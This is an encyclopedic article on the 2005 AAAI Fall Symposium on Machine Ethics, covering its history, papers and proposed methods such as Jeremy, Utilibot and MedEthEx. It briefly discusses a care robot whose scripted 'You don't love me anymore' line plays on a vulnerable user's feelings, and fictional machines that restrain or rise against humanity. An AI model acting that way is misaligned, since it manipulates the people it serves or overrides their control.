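# The 2005 AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics

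## The meeting of November 2005 and what preceded it

The AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics was a meeting on how to give machines ethical principles to act on. It ran from 4 to 6 November 2005 at the Hyatt Regency Crystal City in Arlington, Virginia, and AAAI lists it as one of eight symposia in that year's fall series. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen cochaired it. They used "machine ethics" to mean the study of how machines should behave towards people and other machines, as distinct from computer ethics, the study of how people should use computers.

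AAAI is a learned society for researchers in artificial intelligence. In 2005 it was called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence; it is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its main annual conference covers the whole field and includes hundreds of reviewed papers. Its symposia are far smaller, each bringing together a few dozen people for a couple of days to discuss a single topic, often a young or unsettled one. AAAI publishes the papers as a technical report. Other groups in the hotel that weekend discussed subjects such as the semantic web and AI in the care of the elderly. On the Thursday before, AAAI ran a one-day seminar on research funding for everyone who had registered, which is probably why some citations give 3 November as the start of the machine ethics symposium.

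No programme or attendance figure for the machine ethics symposium seems to be publicly available. The nearest guide to the format is the timetable that MindRACES, a research project on anticipation in cognitive systems, published for its own symposium in the same series. Its first morning began at nine with a 90-minute slot for an invited talk. The machine ethics meeting also had room for posters. The reviewers rejected a paper by Bill Hibbard on super-intelligent machines, and Hibbard's *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* says the organisers then offered him a poster and a short abstract.

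According to the biographical notes in Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good* (2010), cochair Michael Anderson was an associate professor of computer science at the University of Hartford with a long-standing interest in AI, and cochair Susan Leigh Anderson was an emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of Connecticut, specialising in applied ethics. Armen had written a first paper on the subject with both of them the year before the symposium.

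### The idea before 2005

The phrase "machine ethics" dates from 1987, when the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop used it in "A Question of Responsibility", an article for AAAI's own periodical, *AI Magazine*. A year earlier the magazine had carried an essay that asked, among other things, whether an artificial intelligence could make moral decisions. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think explicitly about what those values are. Perhaps, he wrote, they needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He saw a hint of how to begin in Jaime Carbonell's programs, which used ranked goals to control their reasoning. A programmer might rank goals that embodied ethical concepts, though formulating those concepts precisely would be the hard part. Waldrop also expected people to learn from the effort,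 since they would have to explain right and wrong to an entity that knew nothing about either.

Four years later a computer scientist at Boston College went into the practical detail. James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper for a workshop in Florida in May 1991, asked what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging robot should look like. The best-known answer came from fiction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a short story of 1942, run as follows:

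1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Gips rejected Asimov's laws of robotics as "laws for slaves." He wanted robots that behaved more like ethical people, so he went through the main families of ethical theory and asked what a program would need to follow each one. He built nothing himself and called the paper speculative, but he pointed to another paper at the workshop, by Jack Adams-Webber and Ken Ford, as describing the first actual computer system for ethical reasoning he had heard of. He also noted that philosophers' systems often lack the detail a programmer needs, even when they seem well worked out, and he hoped that trying to program them would expose their hidden assumptions.

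### Ethical theories a programmer could use

Gips's survey is a good introduction to the theories used in the 2005 papers. He began with consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. A robot reasoning this way would need a description of the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to score the outcomes, which is the ethical part. Gips wrote the usual kind of score as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the pleasure or well-being of person i and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian, following the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, weights everyone equally. *Act* utilitarianism applies the calculation to each act separately, so the right act is the available one that produces the greatest total well-being.

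Suppose one act would change the well-being of three people by 5, 5 and −3, and another would give each of them 2. The totals are 7 and 6, so an act utilitarian must choose the first act. People object to this kind of result because it leaves the third person worse off. One fix Gips mentions is to give more weight to people who are already badly off. If the third person is one of them and counts double, the totals become 4 and 8, and the utilitarian must choose the second act. This arithmetic seems well suited to a computer, but as Gips saw, the numbers are hard to get, because nobody knows how to predict pleasure or happiness in units that can be compared between people and added up.

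Deontological theories judge acts by duties or rules, not only by their consequences. The most famous is Immanuel Kant's, whose categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A false promise fails this test because if everyone made promises they meant to break, nobody would believe promises and the lie would stop working. Gips thought the imperative hard to program and saw more hope in an explicit list, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". But the rules in any list can conflict, as when a robot's keeping a promise would cause someone pain.

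In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed that duties are *prima facie*, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. In an example from Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, you have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today, and as you leave, a friend to whom you owe a favour calls from a broken-down car. Fidelity is a reason to keep the promise, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and the duty to do good applies to both your parents and your friend. Ross offered no procedure for weighing these duties beyond intuition. Intuition is perhaps enough for people, but a programmer needs something more explicit, and much of the Andersons' work went into looking for a principle to fill this gap.

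From Ross's perspective, the fault in Asimov's Laws is their fixed ranking, in which the First Law always overrides the Second and the Second always overrides the Third. Asimov himself used the results in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a story the Andersons retold in Scientific American. Bullies order a robot to dismantle himself; he must obey, and he cannot resist without harming them. Some defenders of Ross would go further and say that no duty should always rank first.

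Gips also covered virtue ethics, which concerns what sort of character to have. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, and Gips noted that this suited connectionism well, the branch of AI that trains networks on examples instead of writing out rules.

### From artificial moral agents to the call for a field

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen and Gary Varner, with Jason Zinser, published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". Allen told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had worked mostly on animal cognition, had taken postgraduate courses in AI, and had brought in Varner because Varner knew ethics. He started with the technical question of whether anyone could actually compute a theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. The paper also proposed a "Moral Turing Test", named after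 Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its conversation. As Anderson and Anderson describe it in *Machine Ethics* (2011), a machine would pass if it could give correct answers to ethical dilemmas and even justify them. Passing depends only on what the machine produces. Gips had already raised a doubt about this approach by comparing an ethically behaving robot with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that converses in Chinese without, Searle argued, understanding any. Gips left open whether a robot that merely follows its program *is* ethical.

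By then some of the people involved were starting to meet at workshops in Baden-Baden, Germany, on ethical decision making in humans and machines. Iva Smit chaired the workshops from 2002, joined in later years by Wendell Wallach, and participants over the years included Allen and the Andersons.

The cochairs, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Armen, first set out their own position in 2004, when they presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at an AAAI workshop in San Jose, California, whose official subject was the organisation of software agents. They argued that machines were becoming autonomous enough, and their behaviour already mattered enough ethically, that at least some needed an ethical dimension. They discussed the reasons for adding one, its feasibility and its benefits, and described prototype systems, which were the main advance on Gips's paper.

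The Andersons gave their fullest account of why they took up the subject much later, in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published conversation with two Greek philosophers. Michael Anderson recalled that when they conceived the idea, around the turn of the century, most people placed it "firmly in the realm of science fiction" and expected it to stay there. He blamed this on a short-sighted view of which behaviour raises ethical concerns and how soon autonomous systems would be capable of it. The Andersons therefore set out to give evidence that a system's behaviour can matter ethically before the system is fully autonomous, that ethics can be represented and computed, and that ethical principles can guide what such a system does. They kept to immediate, practical problems in the hope of winning over sceptics. Susan Leigh Anderson said the main purpose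 was to make sure that autonomous systems treat people ethically. She added that the work might also make ethics itself clearer and inspire people to behave better, a purpose much like Waldrop's and Gips's.

The founders were recalling these events sixteen years later and may overstate the resistance they met. Still, the first claim is easy to support, even with very simple machines. In their 2011 book, Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, has her show the empty pillbox and then lectures her on the importance of taking it, while a relative watches over the internet, apparently without her knowledge. Nothing in the scene is science fiction, and it raises questions about her autonomy and privacy.

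### The proceedings

AAAI published the symposium's papers as Technical Report FS-05-06, *Machine Ethics*. The contents page (AAAI, 2005) lists a preface and 19 papers, without authors' names. The papers themselves and later citations give authors for 16 of the 19, 22 people in all.

Some of the papers were about what machine ethics was and whether it made sense. James Moor, a philosopher known for his work on computer ethics, wrote on "The Nature and Importance of Machine Ethics", and Susan Leigh Anderson wrote on Asimov's Laws. Steve Torrance, in "A Robust View of Machine Ethics", held that only organic beings are genuinely sentient and that only sentient beings can be full ethical agents. Another paper was titled "Machine Ethics and Human Ethics: A Critical View".

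The largest group, six papers, started from a stated theory or a formal system, an approach that Allen and Wallach later called "top-down". The three cochairs wrote about implementing two ethical theories, Christopher Cloos about a utilitarian robot called Utilibot, and Christopher Grau about whether robots should be utilitarians at all. Thomas Powers wrote about Kant. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello used deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Bringsjord also wrote a paper alone, "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", which he later turned into a journal article (Bringsjord 2008).

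Others looked to cases and data. Bruce McLaren drew lessons from two computer models of ethical reasoning. Marcello Guarini wrote about particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wrote about what statistics could do for ethics. Wallach, Allen and Smit compared top-down methods with bottom-up ones, in which ethical behaviour develops from experience.

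The remaining five dealt with the place of machines in society and law. David Calverley discussed the legal status of a nonbiological machine. Brian Duffy and Gina Joue considered whether robots that live among people should look human and be truly social. Two other papers were titled "The Ambiguous Ethical Status of Autonomous Robots" and "Technological Artifacts as Moral Carriers and Mediators". The most unusual contribution was a short paper from Bucharest, *Moral Intelligence for Human and Artificial Agents* (Pană, 2005). Pană thought human morality too vague and too bound up with preference to be worth copying, whereas nearly everyone else asked how to get some part of it into a machine. She proposed inventing an "artificial ethics" that both people and machines could practise. Her artificial agents would be free, capable of belief and reflection, and even unpredictable, but she gave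 no method for building them.

Most of the authors came from computer science and philosophy, unsurprisingly, since the cochairs insisted that neither field could manage alone. In *Machine Ethics*, an article for *AI Magazine*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) told AI researchers and ethicists to respect each other's expertise. At least one author, Calverley, was an attorney, with some thirty years in private practice. Not everyone worked at a university. A year after the symposium, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) listed their affiliations in *Why Machine Ethics?* as Indiana University, Yale University and the firm E&E Consultants.

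Without an attendance list, it is hard to say who travelled to Arlington, since a name in the proceedings does not prove attendance. Calverley very probably went, since he thanks attendees for their comments and suggestions in *Imagining a non-biological machine as a legal person* (2008), a later article that builds on his symposium paper.

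## What the organisers meant by machine ethics

The cochairs gave their reasons for the symposium in the preface to the proceedings. AAAI also lists a call for participation for the 2005 series, as a leaflet and a brochure, but its page does not include the text, so the preface is the best guide to what the organisers wanted. The cochairs wrote the preface in the past tense, for readers of the volume, and it cannot show what they had asked authors to submit.

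The organisers wrote that research on technology and ethics had mostly dealt with how people use technology, responsibly or not, while a few people had asked how humans ought to treat machines. In both cases, only humans did the ethical reasoning. The organisers argued that at least some machines now needed to do such reasoning too, because machines' behaviour has ethical consequences and they were becoming more autonomous. They said machine ethics would ease people's fears about autonomous systems and might also reveal problems in existing ethical theories.

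### How well the argument holds up

The history is about right. Harris (2022) traced questions about the treatment of machines back to the early years of AI in *The History of AI Rights Research*. In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots, and in 1964 Hilary Putnam thought the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much sooner than anyone expected. But Harris found few in-depth publications from before this century.

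The claim that only humans had done ethical reasoning is more doubtful. Gips had pointed to a computer system for ethical reasoning in 1991, and the cochairs had described their own prototypes in 2004. The claim is true only if "reasoning" means something more than what those programs did.

The argument rests mostly on autonomy, but a machine's behaviour can matter ethically without the machine doing any ethical reasoning, since its designers can do the reasoning in advance. Anderson and Anderson later accepted that this is fairly simple for a cash machine, whose few possible actions a designer can foresee. Their argument is much stronger for a robot that looks after an elderly person, because such a robot will meet situations that nobody planned for. People could supervise it at every step, but then they would lose the benefit of its autonomy. They could also decide not to give it the job.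 The Andersons thought it unwise to let machines act alone where ethicists disagree about what is right. So autonomy makes machine ethics necessary only once people have decided that a machine should do the work.

In their boldest claim, the cochairs wrote that one could argue that the idea of autonomous machines without ethics is "at the root of all fear concerning machine intelligence". Even with that hedge, "all" is too strong. People also fear that machines will take their jobs or that governments will use them for surveillance, and an ethical machine could still put people out of work.

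When the Andersons returned to the point in 2007, they took their examples from fiction, beginning with the robot uprising in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* But Harris notes that people in the play exploit the robots as slaves, and that a "Humanity League" objects to this, so the trouble lies at least partly in how the humans behave. Another counterexample is Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", which cochair Susan Leigh Anderson discusses in her symposium paper, *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*. The story's human characters fear the robot Andrew even though he obeys the Three Laws. Anderson also expected the public to accept a machine that only gives ethical advice more easily than one that tries to behave ethically itself. If she was right, giving machines ethics could cause some fear as well as relieve it.

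The hope of exposing faults in ethical theories, which Waldrop and Gips had shared, is easier to defend, because a program that strictly follows a theory will show what the theory implies in cases its author never considered. But somebody still has to judge whether the result reveals a fault in the theory. Susan Leigh Anderson saw little point in programming a theory without asking whether it was correct, except as practice. She did not expect any theory to answer every dilemma, since even experts disagree about some of them, but she insisted on consistency. She thought machines had an advantage over people in this, because people drop their principles when they get emotional.

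### Where computer ethics ends

The cochairs distinguished machine ethics from the older field of computer ethics by listing that field's usual topics, such as hacking, software property and privacy. The reminder robot in the Andersons' demonstration video illustrates the distinction. Whether a relative may watch the patient over the internet without her knowledge is a question about the relative's conduct, so it belongs to computer ethics.

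Other questions are about the robot's own conduct. It promises to remind the woman when her favourite programme is on, but it may be unable to tell when something else matters more than the promise. In the video, the programme starts while she has company, and she tells the robot to go away. It replies "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off. The guests are delighted, but Anderson and Anderson objected that the line makes a vulnerable person expect a loving relationship, which the robot cannot offer.

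Somebody at the manufacturer presumably wrote that line, which is why Susan Leigh Anderson drew the boundary in a different place from the preface. She counted a designer following ethical principles and building limits into a machine as computer ethics, because a human is doing the ethical thinking. In her view, machine ethics begins when the machine has its own principles to apply, or learns them from examples with correct answers, and uses them to guide what it does. One sign of this, an idea she credited to Michael Anderson, is that the machine can judge a dilemma it has not encountered before.

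The robot's remark falls under machine ethics by the preface's definition, because it is a machine's behaviour towards a user. But by her narrower definition, it belongs to computer ethics until the robot can work out for itself whether to say such things. That definition excludes nearly every machine in use in 2005.

### Moor's classes of agent

James Moor's symposium paper offered a finer scale. The version people usually cite is the one he published in 2006, and he added further examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007). From the simplest upwards, the classes are:

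- Normative agents have a job to do, such as proving theorems, and people can judge how well they do it. There need be nothing ethical about this.
- Ethical impact agents do good or harm, whether or not anybody intended it. A computerised watch may help its owner to be on time, and robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races reduced the demand for slave boys as riders.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks that the customer has the money and pays out the right amount.
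- Explicit ethical agents represent ethical principles and use them to work out what to do in a variety of situations. Moor's examples were fictional: Asimov's robots consult their Laws before acting.
- Full ethical agents also have the consciousness, intentionality (having beliefs, desires and other states that are about something) and free will that people usually credit to themselves. A normal adult human is the standard example.

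Moor's scheme also includes unethical agents. A home computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam is an implicit unethical agent, with what he called built-in vice.

The 2005 version had one more class. In 2006 Moor merged its last two, dropping the separate class for autonomous machines. The Andersons suspected that he dropped it because people disagree about whether a human-made machine can ever be truly autonomous. That disagreement is a little awkward for the preface, where machines' growing autonomy is a main reason for wanting them to be ethical. Moor explained the classes to general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, and Czyszczoń (2025) was still examining how they might be useful to regulators in light of European rules on AI.

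Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones were too ambitious for the time being and implicit ones were too modest. He answered the objection that a machine cannot do ethics without consciousness by noting that a chess program has none and still plays chess, because it gets the right information and processes it well. The comparison is limited because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, while the standards in ethics, as Moor recognised, are fuzzier. He suggested asking a robot to justify its decisions and comparing its reasons with those of good human decision makers.

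### The goal, and two objections to it

Susan Leigh Anderson said the field's ultimate goal was a machine that follows ideal ethical principles in its own decisions, or in Moor's terms, an explicit ethical agent. She wanted to begin with something easier, a program that advises people. An advisor can serve a small group in a few kinds of situation and can ask its users for facts it lacks. It can also leave cases on which experts disagree to its users, whereas a machine acting alone would have to do nothing or choose arbitrarily.

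A trained neural network does not fit this goal very well. It is hard to call explicit because nobody writes principles into it, and hard to call implicit because its designers, unlike those of a cash machine, do not work out its responses in advance. Anderson and Anderson reported the view that such a network falls in a grey area between the two classes, and that a machine might therefore count as ethical without being an explicit agent. The point mattered at the symposium because Guarini, one of the authors there, worked with networks of this kind. Moor thought a network might acquire ethical insight through training, and that the difference between implicit and explicit could be a matter of degree.

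The problem was more serious for Susan Leigh Anderson. A network can pass her test of judging a new dilemma, but Anderson and Anderson explain that she also came to require a machine to justify its behaviour by stating an acceptable principle in language people understand. A network that has only learned to give the right answers cannot state such a principle.

The other objection came from people in the field who did not want machines to make ethical decisions at all. Anderson and Anderson gave as examples Bruce McLaren, one of the symposium's authors, and Helen Seville and Deborah Field, who wrote for the Andersons' 2011 book. McLaren's advisory program pointed out the ethical features of a dilemma and left the decision to the user. Susan Leigh Anderson guessed from this, in 2005, that he would disagree with her.

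Better programming would not necessarily answer this objection. Moor gave the example of a robot that is perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but the woman would rather choose it herself. He thought there could be exceptions, such as distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human relief effort had been incompetent and a robot might be faster and fairer.

### What people might owe to machines

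The cochairs mentioned the treatment of machines only as a subject of earlier research, and their definition covers only how machines behave towards others. Susan Leigh Anderson showed that a program that advises people about their duties to one another can ignore its own moral status, but a machine that acts on its own principles has to determine whether it has any. In Gips's weighted sum of well-being, for instance, the programmer must decide whether to include the robot. Leaving it out gives its well-being a weight of zero, which is also a decision about its moral status.

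She used Andrew to show what was at stake. In the story he carves wood, wins his freedom in court and finally arranges for his brain to fail slowly, like a human one, so that people will accept him as a man. She compared him with several philosophers' criteria for moral standing:

- Bentham asked whether a being can suffer. Andrew quivers when the bullies threaten him.
- Kant required self-consciousness. Andrew tells a robot surgeon to operate "upon me".
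- The contemporary philosopher Michael Tooley held that to have a right to something, one must be capable of desiring it. Andrew tells the judge that he wishes for freedom.

She concluded that Andrew meets most, if not all, of the criteria, and that it is immoral to make such a robot obey the Three Laws because they make it a slave. Asimov could write that Andrew enjoyed his work, but she admitted that if a real robot said the same, a sceptic could always reply that somebody had programmed it to talk that way.

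She therefore added an argument for machines that have no moral standing. Kant thought that animals had none, but that people should still not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals makes people harder towards each other. The Laws leave a robot unable to resist abuse, and she thought that abusing a humanlike robot could have the same effect. She later acknowledged that the Laws bind only robots and do not permit people to do anything, but she thought it natural to read them as if they did. The larger weakness is that her evidence for the effect is a scene in the story, in which the bullies go on to insult Andrew's human rescuer. The argument also gets weaker the less a machine resembles a person, so it gives little reason not to mistreat a cash machine.

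Steve Torrance, in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, set out a position that would exclude Andrew altogether. It consists of four claims:

1. Organisms differ fundamentally from "mere" machines.
2. Only organisms can have moral status in their own right.
3. Only beings that can feel are proper subjects of moral concern or moral judgement.
4. Only organisms can feel.

The Andersons later summarised Torrance as having argued this, but he wrote that the position "may well be wrong" and asked only that people take it seriously. He also allowed that an artificial organism could qualify.

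He drew support from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-creation. A living thing constantly rebuilds itself and maintains a boundary with its surroundings. Some theorists hold that this gives it purposes of its own, whereas an artefact has only the purposes people give it. But the theory applies even to a single cell, and few people would say that a cell can feel. Even if feeling requires self-maintenance, it probably requires something more.

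Torrance himself also raised a difficulty for the robust view. Suppose a ski resort lets a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. If the computer decides badly, people may want to hold it responsible in some sense. They would not do so with a faulty cable car, even though the computer has no more interests of its own than the cable car does. This suggests that a machine could be responsible for its actions without anybody owing it anything, which the robust view denies. Even if the robust view is correct, Torrance still expected machine ethics to produce useful moral advisors and robots with built-in duties of care, although he thought such duties would have no more to do with genuine morality than giving Ritalin to hyperactive children does.

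The attorney David Calverley approached the question through law, where a person does not have to be human. Corporations are legal persons, though nobody supposes that they feel pain. He argued that the law relies on an everyday psychology in which people act intentionally when they form an intention from their beliefs and desires and carry it out knowingly. If a machine could do the same, that would be at least part of a case for treating it as a legal person. This approach avoids having to prove that a machine is sentient, but a right to own property or to sue does not show that its holder can be harmed in a moral sense. Calverley was also aware that the law treated human beings as property under slavery, and he asked whether people might one day put a machine in the same position.

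## How the papers proposed to put ethics into machines

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit divided the possible methods into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer picks an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's, and turns it into instructions, while a bottom-up designer gives the machine goals or examples and lets it develop its own way of meeting them. Top-down methods let people see which standard the machine follows, but somebody has to choose the theory and make it precise enough to program. Bottom-up methods postpone that choice but make it harder to know what the machine has learned. The cochairs' second prototype combined the two approaches. Some of the symposium's systems were running programs, and others were only sketches.

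### Calculating well-being

The cochairs' first prototype was Jeremy, an advisory program that applied the act utilitarianism of its namesake, Jeremy Bentham. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the user enters each possible action and each person it would affect, then picks rough estimates of pleasure and likelihood from a list. Pleasure runs from "very displeasurable" (−2) to "very pleasurable" (2), and likelihood is "very likely" (0.8), "somewhat likely" (0.5) or "not very likely" (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two scores for each person, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

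Suppose a friend invites a woman to a concert on the day she has promised to visit her grandmother. With invented estimates, the sum might look like this:

| | Visit | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Friend | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Grandmother | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Jeremy recommends the concert. The promise itself doesn't count, because in this theory a promise matters only through its effects on pleasure. Jeremy also leaves out how long the feelings last, although the cochairs' full formula includes duration: total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability). If the grandmother's disappointment lasted three days and everything else one day, the concert's total would fall to −0.6 and the visit would have the higher total.

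The cochairs thought that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because it does the arithmetic strictly, favours nobody and can consider every option. But the user supplies all the estimates, so a woman who badly wants to hear the concert can easily get the answer she wants. The cochairs did not think the theory was good enough, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists consider wrong.

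Christopher Cloos wanted a household robot to do this kind of calculation for itself. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, began with accidents in the home, which cause about 12 million nonfatal injuries a year. An existing home robot, Care-O-bot, relied on backup sensors and limits on its movements. Cloos thought that hard-coded safety of this kind would not be enough as robots became more autonomous. His Utilibot would work out the safest course whatever it was doing, using four modules:

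1. The User Network estimates the state of a person's health. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a web of probabilities that links causes to effects and each moment to the next. It starts from a medical questionnaire and receives live readings from a wireless monitor that the person wears. High blood pressure, numbness and a changed heart trace would together raise its estimate that the person is having a stroke.
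2. The Environment Network does the same for the house. It holds figures such as the probability of a fall on a wet floor, and it maps where the hazards are.
3. The Decision Network combines the first two with the actions open to the robot and gives each possible outcome a utility, from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F (42°C) scores −1000, and a fever of 104°F (40°C) might score −800.
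4. The planner looks for the best sequence of actions. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities and each state carries a reward, and it computes what to do in every state the robot might reach.

Mopping the floor was one of the three chores Cloos chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's health scores 900 if she doesn't fall and −700 if she does, and that anyone who crosses a wet floor has a 5% chance of falling. If the robot mops now, there is a 40% chance that she will cross the floor before it dries, so her risk of falling is 2% and the expected utility is 0.98 × 900 + 0.02 × (−700) = 868. At night the chance that she will cross it is only 5%, so the risk is 0.25% and the expected utility is 896. The robot should therefore wait until night, as Cloos wanted. But not mopping at all scores 900, so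 a robot that counted only vital signs would never mop.

The planner can avoid this by adding a reward for finishing the job. A reward of 10 raises the value of night mopping to 906, and the robot mops, but a reward of 2 is too small. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk of a broken hip is acceptable for a clean floor. Cloos said his scale avoided arbitrariness because healthy vital signs are the same for the whole species, but nobody can derive the size of this reward from biology.

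Utilibot also depends on its medical knowledge, because a robot that maximises expected well-being can do harm if its expectations are wrong. In an emergency, it would call an ambulance, give the person a chewable aspirin and oxygen, and send the vital signs to the hospital. Cloos called these actions non-threatening and recommended aspirin for strokes, but aspirin can make a stroke worse if bleeding is the cause, and it takes a scan to find out.

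Cloos only sketched Utilibot, and suggested testing the first version with a single user in a laboratory full of sensors. That version would hardly be utilitarian, since it would consider only one person's well-being. The second version would measure pleasure and pain, and only the third would add another person. The first two versions therefore avoid the best-known objections to utilitarianism, which arise when one person's gain can justify another's loss.

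Christopher Grau took up those objections using the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer decides to restrain humanity for its own protection. In *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, a later draft of his symposium paper, Grau (2009) points out that the film gives no reason to think the computer has miscalculated. People worry about where a correct calculation might lead. For example, a utilitarian doctor could kill one healthy but lonely patient and use his organs to save five others, if this produced the most happiness.

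In another scene, a robot can save either the film's hero, who has a 45% chance of survival, or a young girl, who has an 11% chance, and it saves the hero. On these odds, saving the girl would have to do about four times as much good to be the better choice. Grau notes that this is possible, since she has a long life ahead of her and the hero is rather grumpy. But the hero seems to object to the robot calculating at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly argued that a man who stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife before a stranger has "one thought too many", and that a theory requiring this thought cuts people off from the attachments that make their lives their own.

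Grau considered Williams's objection powerful for humans but perhaps not for robots, which need not have the attachments it relies on. He thought it might even be wrong to give robots such attachments and then require them to set them aside. This is a good answer to Williams, but it doesn't address the case of the lonely patient, who loses his organs whether the doctor is a human or a robot.

### Following rules and proving permissions

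Rule-based theories seem to need fewer predictions. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) thought Kant's theory was promising for machines because its judgements have a computational structure. The machine would take a maxim (a statement of what somebody proposes to do and why) and suppose that everyone acted on it. It would then check for contradictions and classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

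Powers saw that the test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. A false promise, for example, is not a formal contradiction unless the machine also knows that promises depend on trust. Powers considered adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but whoever writes them would then make many of the ethical judgments for the machine.

Common-sense rules also have exceptions, so the machine's reasoning might have to be non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, it may be permissible to keep a friend's secret until you learn that the secret is a planned murder. If the machine builds up a stock of maxims and rejects any new one that contradicts them, its ethics could also depend on the order in which it processes them. Powers examined whether a Kantian machine was feasible but did not build one.

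Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello left the choice of ethical theory to others. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello 2006), a journal version of their proposal, sets out the method at length. Human overseers choose an ethical code, which may mix theories, for example by using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing. Experts write the code as formulas in a deontic logic. They add general truths about time and events, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of the hospital. The robot may then perform an action only if a proof from these premises shows that the action is permissible, and people must be able to read the proof in plain English. The robot must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, unless its obligations conflict.

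The slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006) describe an imagined intensive care unit in 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and another looks after a stable patient who badly needs an expensive painkiller. The first robot could end the life support, and the second could delay the drug. Under one possible code, the first robot ends the life support. Another code forbids both acts, and a proof shows that things turn out well if the overseers choose it. The team demonstrated this using logic on a computer, without robots or patients.

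The three authors preferred proof to testing because software that has passed every test can still fail later. A valid proof guarantees that an action is permissible under the code if its premises are true, but not that the code is any good. A proof from the code that ends the life support would be just as valid. A proof also cannot show that the formulas express what the overseers meant or that the robot has its facts right. A robot that mistakes one patient for another could prove that it may give the wrong injection. People would have to check these premises by observation and testing, the methods the authors distrusted.

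The robot may also fail to find a proof in time. It must then do nothing, which the code may forbid if the patient is in pain. The proposed solution is to have people help with the reasoning, because machines are, in Bringsjord's words, "such dim reasoners". That might work in a hospital, but it is less plausible on a battlefield, where the authors also expected robots to face such decisions.

### Learning from cases

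The cochairs' second prototype started from Ross's duties and added a way to settle conflicts between them, which Ross had left to intuition. They developed it in MedEthEx, a medical advisor they also wrote up for the neighbouring symposium on care of the elderly.

MedEthEx deals with one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option has a score from −2 to 2 for how far it violates or satisfies each of three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

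| Patient's refusal | Accept | Try again | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | −2, −2, 2 | 2, 2, −1 | Accept |
| Medicine that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, −1, 1 | 0, 1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, because the patient denies having cancer | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, −1 | Try again |
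| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | 0, −2, 1 | 0, 2, −1 | Try again |

Adding up the scores without weights gives the wrong answer in the first case, where trying again scores 3 against −2. Weighting the duties does not help either, because no positive weights give the right answer in both the first and third cases. If h, b and a are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, the first case requires 3a > 4(h + b), while the third requires h + b > a.

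The cochairs therefore used inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The program found that a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or sacrifice a large benefit. This principle gave the right answer in the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. The Andersons wrote in Philosophy Now that they believed nobody had stated it before, although it was implicit in what ethicists had already decided.

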